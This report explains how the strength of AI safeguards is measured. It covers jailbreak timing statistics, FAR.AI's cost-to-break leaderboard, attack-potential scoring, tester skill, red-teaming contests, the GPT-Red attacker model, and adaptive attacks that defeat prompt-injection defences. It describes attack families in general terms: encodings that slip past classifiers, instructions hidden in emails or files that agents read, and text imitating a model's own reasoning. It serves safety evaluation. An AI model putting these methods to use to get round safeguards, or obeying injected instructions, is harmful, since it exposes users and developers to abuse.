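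The *hazard* is the rate of success among testers who haven't yet succeeded. If it has a constant value λ, the time to success follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, and the share of testers still unsuccessful after t hours is e^(−λt). The estimate of λ is the number of successes divided by all the hours worked, including those of the unsuccessful testers. Here that is 3/62, or about 0.048 per hour, which gives an average time of about 21 hours, twice the average for the successful testers alone.

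A constant hazard means that someone who has searched for ten hours is no more likely to succeed in the next hour than someone who has just started. The hazard may be nearly constant for a program that tries random combinations of attacks. A person usually learns from failures, which raises the hazard, but may also run out of good ideas, which lowers it.

### How much does a 40-fold difference prove?

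We can use this model to work out how much we can infer about the safeguards from the institute's two times. Let T₁ = 10 minutes and T₂ = 420 minutes be the observed times, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the average times that many equally skilled experts would need to break each safeguard. The observed ratio T₂/T₁ is 42, and we want to know what θ₂/θ₁ could be.

If each time is one independent draw from an exponential distribution, then

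(T₂/θ₂) / (T₁/θ₁)

follows an F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. The probability that such a ratio falls below x is x/(1 + x). It therefore falls below 1/39 in 2.5% of cases and above 39 in another 2.5%, which gives a 95% interval for θ₂/θ₁ from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or from about 1.1 to 1,600.

The second safeguard might be barely stronger than the first or more than a thousand times stronger. The interval is this wide because individual search times vary widely under a constant hazard. If ten experts had attacked each system and their average times had also differed by a factor of 42, the interval would run from about 17 to 103. For the six and seven hours, where the ratio is 6/7, the later safeguard could be anywhere from 45 times weaker to 33 times stronger by the same calculation, even if the two tests had been identical in every other way.

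The exponential model, in which the hazard is constant, also fits the 40-fold case poorly because the first attack was already public. An expert who tries a known attack finds out within minutes whether it works. If it fails, the expert has to search for another, which takes an unknown amount of time. The hazard is therefore high at the start and drops sharply once the known attacks are used up.

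If the first developer had blocked that one published attack the day before the test and changed nothing else, the expert might have searched for five hours, making the ratio 1.4 instead of 42. The ten-minute result mainly measures whether the developer had kept up with published attacks, while the seven-hour result measures how hard it was to invent a new one. Both measurements are useful, but the institute published only one of them for each system.

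The interval also doesn't account for how the institute chose the pair. The institute says its report is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to benchmark particular models. A pair chosen to illustrate progress will tend to show a larger gap than a random pair. The move from a public attack to a new one still seems to me better evidence of progress than the number 40.

### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to break four leading models by using a program, which can repeat a search far more often than an expert can. The team's toolkit, built at FAR.AI, contains 67 building blocks for attacks, including fictional framings, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. Most came from public sources, and the team adapted them because developers often block the exact published wording. The blocks can be combined into more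 than 100 million possible attacks. The team ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

The team ran this fixed attack set on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining attacks had to succeed on at least half of 24 other requests before the team tried them on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, or three-quarters.

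| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

The three-quarters threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated judge misses many successes. When the team checked 600 responses by hand, the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates also held for the strongest attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the number in the table.

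The first two prices are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The $14,200 is a lower bound, not the amount spent. Timm and colleagues used a lower bound because they found no universal jailbreaks for that model, so calculating an average would have meant dividing by zero. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

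This is censoring again, measured in dollars instead of hours. The true price could be $15,000 or $15 million, and there may be no universal jailbreak among these combinations. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 bound in biology, where no attack on either reached the threshold, so we can't tell from these results whether Claude's biology safeguards are stronger than Grok's. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this by claiming that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain.

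### Three prices for the same safeguard

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the effort needed to find the first. Their attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on more requests, up to 103 in total. At conventional error rates, 103 requests are enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

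Suppose each attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten passes the first screen, and one in fifty is universal. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate and tests 50 candidates to find a universal one, which costs about $44. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts on each of the 50 candidates and spend about $258.

The full formula also gives a higher estimate of effort when the successful attacks are close copies of one another, since ten versions of one trick reveal fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks. This adjustment makes sense for measuring how many weaknesses a safeguard has, but it is less convincing for measuring search time, because an attacker picking candidates at random finds a copy as easily as an original.

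For Grok's cyber safeguards, these methods give an average cost of $24 per jailbreak and an estimated cost for the first jailbreak of $206 with screening or $954 without it. For Gemini's, removing screening raises the estimate from $581 to about $6,200, which changes the rating from "moderate" to "strong" on the team's scale. The order of the four models stayed the same whenever the team changed one setting at a time, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any single price.

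All of these prices also exclude the cost of the toolkit. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has it, so the $58 covers running the search but not the months of skilled work that may have gone into building the toolkit. But a skilled tester can make the search much cheaper. On Grok, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with only 6% of the random ones.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a model must withstand known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks in the five domains. The standard covers only attacks that other developers' existing defences can already stop, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks because they take too many resources to run at this scale, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable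 to them.

GPT-5.5 shows how much that omission can matter. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak with either random or expert-built attacks, but the UK institute's experts had broken an earlier version of its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI's repairs may account for some of the difference. Even so, six hours of an expert's time at $300 an hour would have cost $1,800, far less than $14,200.

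### Scoring more than time

Hours and dollars don't capture everything an attacker needs. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, has a broader measure called *attack potential*. An evaluator assigns points to an attack for the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment it requires. More points mean a more demanding attack.

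The table shows how the institute's seven-hour biology attack would score using the general point values in version 3.1 of the evaluation method. The institute has not published such a score, so some entries are assumptions.

| Factor | Seven-hour attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public information only (assumed) | 0 |
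| Access | Easy, but with some risk of detection (assumed) | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer (assumed) | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

An attacker with only "basic" potential could carry out an attack that totals 9 points or fewer. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (10–13), "moderate" (14–19), "high" (20–24) and, above that, "beyond high". If the expert had relied on restricted information from the developer, the attack would get three more points and move up to enhanced-basic. It is plausible that the expert did, because the institute works closely with developers, and in that case an outsider would need more than seven hours.

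The ten-minute attack also scores 0 for time, since the lowest band covers everything up to a day, so the 40-fold difference in time has no effect on the score. The scores differ only in expertise. Applying a published attack might take a "proficient" person, worth 3 points, so the total would be 4 instead of 7. This agrees with the earlier point that the move from a public attack to a new one matters more than the ratio of the times. But a scale that gives ten minutes and seven hours the same score is too coarse for chatbots, and safeguard testers would need to divide the first day into smaller bands.

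The equipment score would also fill a gap in FAR.AI's prices. A toolkit of custom attack programs could count as "specialised" equipment, worth 4 points. The $58 attack on Grok would then score 8, assuming a proficient user and the same easy access, which is slightly more than the seven-hour attack by an expert with an ordinary computer. The points are a convention, and nobody has shown that four points of equipment hinder an attacker as much as four points of expertise.

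Smart-card evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Evaluators of universal jailbreaks need to do the same, because once someone publishes the seven-hour attack, a layman with an ordinary computer could repeat it in minutes. The score would then fall from 7 to 1 and stay there until the developer blocked the attack.

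## How much does the result depend on who is testing?

Expertise is only one of five entries in an attack-potential score, but it can change a result more than switching to another company's model does. On the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, the experienced red-teamer and the random program each had more success against Grok 4.5 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 46% of the red-teamer's attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random attacks on Grok, so anyone who saw only those two figures would conclude that Grok was far safer.

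### Four kinds of skill

Organisers often call testers "expert" without saying what they are expert in. A biologist can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one but may never have attacked a chatbot. A veteran of jailbreak contests may know no biology but knows which attacks tend to work, and someone who spent last month on the same product knows what its classifier blocks. A beginner may still succeed by continuing after everyone else has stopped.

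| Kind of skill | What it helps with | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Asking for the right details and spotting wrong answers | Qualifications, and a score on harmless exam questions from the domain |
| Experience of attacking models | Choosing attacks that are likely to work | Earlier rounds and successes, and a timed attempt on an old system |
| Familiarity with this system | Skipping attacks that its safeguards already block | Hours spent on it or its predecessors, and any documents about its safeguards |
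| Persistence | Trying again after failures | Inputs and hours used, and when each tester gave up |

A full log already covers persistence, but organisers should record the other three before the round starts, so that a tester's success doesn't influence how anyone describes that tester's background. A timed attempt on an old system is better evidence than a CV because it measures what the tester can do, but it is fair only if none of the testers has attacked that system before.

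The record should also name any AI assistant the testers use, since the assistant's knowledge adds to theirs. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which covers hacking contests and not AI safeguards, concludes that fully autonomous AI teams were "only as good as their domain knowledge". On one challenge, a human team gave its AI system only the challenge text and did no better than the autonomous teams, which suggests that a tester who just passes on the assignment adds little to the assistant's skill.

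### What 324 crowd workers achieved

Early evidence of how much testers differ comes from an Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 US crowd workers tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. They attacked twelve versions of it, which combined three model sizes with one of three safety measures or none. The researchers assigned the versions at random and didn't tell the workers which one they had. After each conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and a separate model scored how harmful the chatbot's worst reply was.

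Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a regression with a term for every worker to separate each worker's ability from the effect of the model version they attacked. Some workers were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies. The number of attacks was a poor measure of each worker's effort, because Anthropic paid most workers for each set of five conversations and some of them reused a single template, asking for insults and changing one or two words each time.

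The main differences between the versions remained when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in ability, probably because random assignment spread good and bad attackers across all twelve versions. Two rounds held a year apart don't have this protection if different people take part.

Ganguli and colleagues had no record of the workers' subject knowledge, so when an attack asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs, they didn't know whether the worker could recognise a correct answer. Even on ordinary topics, people disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread and rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among their ratings and the original worker's was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no raised kappa to 0.49. A worker's self-reported success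 rate therefore depends partly on how generously that worker rated, so the researchers had good reason to estimate ability from the separate harmfulness score.

The 324 workers also missed at least one whole class of attack in tens of thousands of attempts. In informal tests, a few Anthropic staff who knew the system well got harmful replies by asking the chatbot to play a malevolent character, and the dataset contains no such attack.

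### A contest with nearly 2,000 attackers

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded over 62,000 times. The organisers hid the models' names, which made it harder for participants to use what they already knew about a particular model.

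The published results don't break down successes by participant, but the average is about 31 each. Gray Swan credits one of the joint leaders, a security engineer, with 924 different successes, about 30 times the average. Since 924 is 21 × 44, the leaders may have broken all 44 scenarios on 21 models and run out of targets. In that case the contest was too easy to show how much the best testers differed, except in speed.

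Many participants, however, never succeed: Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in a later tally for 26 models, reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 red-teamers (26%) had any success. Those who did averaged 133 successes each. The overall average of 35 represents neither group, and it would fall if more beginners joined. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced in October 2026 that a redesigned platform would make red-teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds, so newcomers alone could lower the success rate in later contests.

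Prizes also affect who takes part and how long they stay. The rules on Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page offered $100 to each of the first 50 new users to succeed, and fast-tracked job interviews to the ten participants with the most successes. The $100 prize attracts beginners who might stop after one success, while the interviews reward persistence.

The result can depend heavily on how many attempts a tester makes. About 3.4% of the attempts in the 2025 contest succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, a participant who stopped after ten attempts would have a 30% chance of at least one success, and one who made 100 would have a 97% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because some people learn from failures and others repeat them. But the pattern was similar when the researchers replayed selected attacks from the contest. A single attempt broke the models in 20%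 to 60% of scenarios, and 10 to 100 attempts broke most models in nearly all of them.

The average number of attempts per participant also varies between contests. It was about 900 in the 2025 contest and about 1,300 in the later tally. In another Gray Swan contest, which NIST helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 600 per participant.

Testers improve with practice, even within a month, so inviting the same people back a year later does not keep the level of skill constant. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and the organisers caution that this may have inflated the success rate against it, because participants had had time to practise and could try attacks that had worked on other models. The Blizzard engineer has since become far more experienced, taking part in more than 1,000 challenges on the platform in nearly a year,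 according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

### People and programs

Studies that compare human and automated attackers have the same problem, because they usually change something else as well. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), from the data company Scale AI, compared expert human red-teamers with six automated attacks on four defences and found that the humans had markedly higher success rates. The humans' 537 successful conversations contained 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five each. Few automated attacks at the time could continue over several messages, and developers had mostly tested their defences against single messages. The result therefore shows the value of follow-up prompts as much as that of human judgement.

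A year later, the advantage had apparently shifted to automated attacks. Crucible, a free platform from the security company Dreadnode, hosts puzzles in which users try to defeat AI systems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 of these puzzles, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because Crucible confirms each solution with a cryptographically signed token.

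But participants chose their own method. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes two ways to attack each puzzle, a chat window for manual attacks and a programming interface for automated ones. People who write code for their attacks probably have more technical experience than people who type into a chat window, so they might have done better by hand too. Dreadnode would have had to assign the methods at random to find out how much of the 22-point gap came from automation.

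AI models can also attack without a person directing each step. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, leading models solved up to 61% of the 70 attack puzzles in AIRTBench and were over 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on difficult ones.

In 2026, OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red and several defender models trained together. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their task. In one test, GPT-Red planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, using scenarios it had not trained on. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in a small share.

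The human red-teamers in this comparison may have been at a disadvantage. *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the researchers took an existing dataset of human attacks and had GPT-Red replace each one with a new attack. GPT-Red adjusts its attacks based on how its target responds. If the people had written their attacks for other models, they had no such chance to adapt to GPT-5.1. The paper adds that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers.

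A second experiment is easier to interpret because only the attacker varied. The researchers gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same red-teaming software and the same ten data-theft scenarios, and GPT-Red stole data in more of them. The difference must come from the attackers, and the most likely cause is GPT-Red's training in attacking models, which is comparable to a human tester's experience.

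GPT-Red has become a less independent tester because OpenAI trains its own models on GPT-Red's attacks. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but an equally skilled attacker with different methods might succeed far more often.

Automation could eventually affect the skill of human testers as well. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that programs should complement human judgement, and warns that badly designed automation could limit the growth of human expertise. If programs take over the routine attacks, testers in later rounds may have had less practice than those in earlier rounds.

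### The gap between attacker and target

Models are convenient for studying skill because researchers can measure an attacker and its target with the same exam. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 attacker models against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. The researchers first removed the attackers' own refusal training, since refusals would not measure their ability to attack. Each attacker then tried 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, using up to four automated methods that imitate human tactics such as role play and gradual escalation. A separate judge scored every answer, and the researchers kept the success rate of the best method for each pair.

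MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, served as the measure of capability. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any single target, however, the relationship was S-shaped. Success stayed near zero while the target was much more capable than the attacker, climbed steeply as the two came closer, and levelled off once the attacker was well ahead.

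Panfilov and colleagues describe the curve with log-odds. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has 1 and a 27% chance has −1. If the attacker's exam score is A and the target's is T, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(A) − logit(T),

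and the median line across the targets is

logit(p) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

| Capability gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1% |
| −1 | 7% |
| 0 | 31% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 94% |

This makes the results of repeated tests hard to compare. Suppose an AI assistant that scores 40% on the exam carries out the attacks, and the target scores 80%. The formula predicts a success rate of 2%. If the testers have an assistant that scores 60% by the next round, the predicted rate rises to 8% against the same target. If the developer has also replaced the target with one that scores 90%, the rate is 2% again. A reader who saw 2% in both rounds would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the assistant and the target had both improved a great deal.

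The researchers also use the line to predict that a human tester's success rate will keep falling as models improve, representing the tester by a fixed exam score of 89.8%. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's ability to attack, and the four methods don't cover everything people do. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, a human who discovers a weakness with one request can use it on the next, whereas their automated attacks started afresh each time. A specially trained attacker such as GPT-Red may also attack much better than we would expect from its exam score. Human testers can get new AI assistants too, so their skill needn't stay fixed.

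A target's capability is an even less reliable guide to how well it resists attack. Four early Llama models withstood far more capable attackers than the curve predicts, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The UK AI Security Institute reported a weak link between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097) in the Gray Swan contest. Attacks succeeded at substantially different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two were about equally capable. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not proportionally more robust.

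Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, report an R² of 0.83 between capability and vulnerability once they leave out the four Llama models. The range of targets probably explains much of this disagreement. Their targets ranged from a tiny Llama model to o3, while the contest included only leading models, whose capabilities were closer together. A large gap in capability may well predict who wins, even though the small differences among leading models predict little.

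In the study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections, such as psychology, than with scores on its science and engineering sections, so persuasion may help an attacker more than technical knowledge does. All the correlations were high, though, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

Another experiment in the study helps explain when subject knowledge matters. Each attacker had a helper model that ranked its attempts, and the researchers swapped weak helpers for strong ones. A better helper raised the success rate when only the top-ranked attempt counted, but made almost no difference when the outside judge scored all 25 attempts. Similarly, a biologist's ability to recognise a correct answer may be valuable when each human tester can submit only a few attempts, but much less so when the judges grade everything.

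### Skill minus strength

The same idea works without an exam. Give each tester a skill a and each safeguard a strength s, and let the log-odds of success be the difference:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − s.

Psychologists use this formula, the Rasch model, to score exams, with a student in place of the tester and a question in place of the safeguard. Here p is the chance of success under fixed rules, such as one request and ten attempts, and changing those rules would change the numbers.

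For example, a novice with a skill of 0 and an expert with a skill of 2 might each attack two safeguards, with strengths of 1 and 3. The expert's log-odds of success against the stronger safeguard are 2 − 3 = −1, so the probability of success is p = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%.

| | Safeguard of strength 1 | Safeguard of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (skill 0) | 27% | 5% |
| Expert (skill 2) | 73% | 27% |

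The novice against the weaker safeguard and the expert against the stronger one both succeed 27% of the time, so a developer that tested the first safeguard with novices and the second with experts would see no improvement. The expert's advantage is 2 in log-odds against both safeguards, which means that the expert's odds of success are e² ≈ 7.4 times the novice's. In percentage points, the same advantage seems to depend on the safeguard, at 46 against the weaker one and 22 against the stronger.

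The prediction depends only on the difference between the testers' skill and the safeguard's strength, so adding 1 to every skill and every strength would leave the table unchanged. A higher success rate in a later round could therefore mean either better testers or a weaker safeguard. Distinguishing between the two requires an anchor, such as an old system that both groups of testers attack.

The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues provides real data for a small check of the formula. The two "testers" are the program that combined attacks at random and the experienced red-teamer, and p is the share of their attacks that were universal jailbreaks.

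| | Random program | Experienced red-teamer | Red-teamer's advantage in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% (log-odds −2.70) | 77.0% (1.21) | 3.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% (−4.00) | 46.2% (−0.15) | 3.85 |

The advantage is nearly the same on both models. Given only the other three rates, the formula would have predicted 48% for the red-teamer on Gemini, and the actual figure was 46%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the random program had only 18 successes on Gemini, and a single comparison can match by luck. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol provide no further evidence, because their rates were zero and a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Their safeguards are evidently stronger, but the formula can't measure by how much.

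According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the red-teamer's attacks were also far more likely than the random ones to work in three or more risk domains at once. This calculation doesn't include that advantage, because it gives the same weight to an attack that works in only one domain.

### One trick against a strong safeguard

The formula assumes that all testers would rank the safeguards in the same order of difficulty, but a specialist can be an exception. Suppose the stronger safeguard protects a capable model with a classifier, and the specialist knows an encoding that the model can read but the classifier can't. The weaker safeguard has no classifier, but its model can't read the encoding either and answers with nonsense. The specialist might succeed 90% of the time against the stronger safeguard and 5% of the time against the weaker one.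 The formula can fit these two rates only if the stronger safeguard is about 5 points weaker than the other, while the novice's and the expert's results both imply that it is 2 points stronger.

One such person can change the result of a whole round. If ten of the novices from the table test each safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% against the weaker safeguard and 38% against the stronger. If the specialist replaces one novice, both chances become 94%, but the average success rate against the stronger safeguard rises only from 5% to 13%. A developer who reports the average would still rank the two safeguards correctly for novices working alone. But if the specialist publishes the trick, the novices can use it too, and the average no longer reflects their chances of success.

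The Gray Swan contest provides evidence for and against a single scale. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, as the formula predicts. But models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, which a single number for each model can't represent. One reusable attack succeeded in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models and in only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, even though Llama was among the models most vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models.

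A specialist's advantage can also disappear quickly. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that text imitating a model's own reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and human participants in the 2025 contest had used the same class of attack. Help Net Security reports that it works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate of a tester who relied on this attack alone would fall by more than 5 points in log-odds. The formula would treat that fall as the safeguard becoming equally stronger against everyone, including testers who had never used the attack.

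## How do attacks and safeguards change between rounds?

Most attacks stop working once a developer learns about them, as happened with the one that imitated a model's own reasoning. After someone reports an attack, the developer patches the safeguard. Testers who try the same attack in the next round fail and look for a new one.

People who find jailbreaks don't always report them. Anthropic pays rewards for universal jailbreaks, but it also hires outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. It keeps several rapid responses ready, with different trade-offs. For example, a developer might block one wording within hours, then spend weeks retraining a classifier to catch the whole class of attack.

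### Two ways a fixed attack set can mislead

Suppose an expert could think of 10,000 ways to attack a safeguard, of which 200 would work. If the expert tries ten an hour at random, it takes about 50 attempts, or five hours, to find one that works. A fixed attack set contains 40 of the 200 working attacks. After each round, the developer patches ten of those 40 and changes nothing else.

| Round | Success rate of the fixed set | Working attacks left | Expert's average search |
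|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 5.0 hours |
| 2 | 75% | 190 | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 180 | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 25% | 170 | 5.9 hours |
| 5 | 0% | 160 | 6.3 hours |

Results on the fixed set improve steadily to complete success, while the expert needs only an hour and a quarter longer than before. If the developer had also added image input during that time, and this had created 40 new ways past the safeguards, the expert would have noticed no difference.

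A fixed set can also miss real progress. If the developer had left the 40 listed attacks alone and blocked 150 of the other 160, the success rate on the set would still be 100%, but the expert's search would take 20 hours. A fixed set also can't show progress if its attacks almost never succeed to begin with. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, also tested a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, and the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Even a defence that did nothing would look excellent in that test.

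### From 11% to 81% on the same model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, measured how much new attacks can change a result. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read while working for its user. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

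The October model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red team with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks on a random part of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those settings.

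The model was the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from the attacks. The increase was about 3.5 in log-odds, nearly as large as the experienced red-teamer's advantage over the random program on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The October model may still have been an improvement on its predecessor. The team developed its attacks for the October model, and a team that attacked the older one might have reached 81% with less work.

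CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average stayed lower because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. For example, a task with a 5% chance per attempt would reach only 72% after 25 attempts.

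### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually relied on fixed attack sets or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

The new attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them and uses the best to produce the next batch. A program can run this loop by following the model's gradients, by reinforcement learning or by a search that mutates earlier attacks. People can run it too, and more than 500 took part in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

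| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% on both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% on both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% on all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
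| | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the check |

Some of these defences had already been tested with fixed attacks on the same benchmark. AgentDojo's own attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% in the retest. Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time.

On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, and the contest participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants' result combines the successes of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the program.

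The retest shows that an attacker can defeat these defences, but it doesn't measure the resources this takes. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could withstand a strong attacker. They also gave the search program each detector's confidence score, which a company could hide from its users. The percentages don't rank the defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original benchmark where they could.

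The results also depend on which side moved last. When a developer tests a new defence on old attacks, the defender has the last move. In the retest the attacker had it, and the researchers counted the successful attacks without anyone repairing the defences first. In live use, the developer would get a chance to repair them.

### The gap in 2026

Later studies have mostly found that testing with fixed attacks overstates the strength of a defence, though by varying amounts. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

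PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks in that study, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks on the same three defences succeeded 71% to 96% of the time. The models and the attackers' resources differed between the two studies, so "adaptive" describes how an attack is developed but not how strong it is.

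An adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. In *AutoDojo*, generated adaptive attacks restored a meaningful success rate against most defences that had suppressed the fixed attack. In a few cases, though, they did worse than the fixed attack, mainly against defences that were already weak. A team that replaced its fixed set with a generator could therefore report an improvement in its safeguards that was due to weaker attacks. It could avoid this by running both and reporting the higher success rate.

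Defences can also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to ignore an attack, one based on its internal activations and one on its written answers. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the method based on answers did better against fixed attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking program against each defended model. These programs succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method based on answers and 37.0% of the time against the one based on activations.

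Some newer defences use fixed rules outside the model to restrict what an agent can do, which may make them harder to get around than a classifier. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), some developers of these defences have attacked their own systems, but the field has no standard, independent adaptive test for such defences. *AutoDojo* found attacks that defeated such defences, usually ones that also relied on a language model's judgement.

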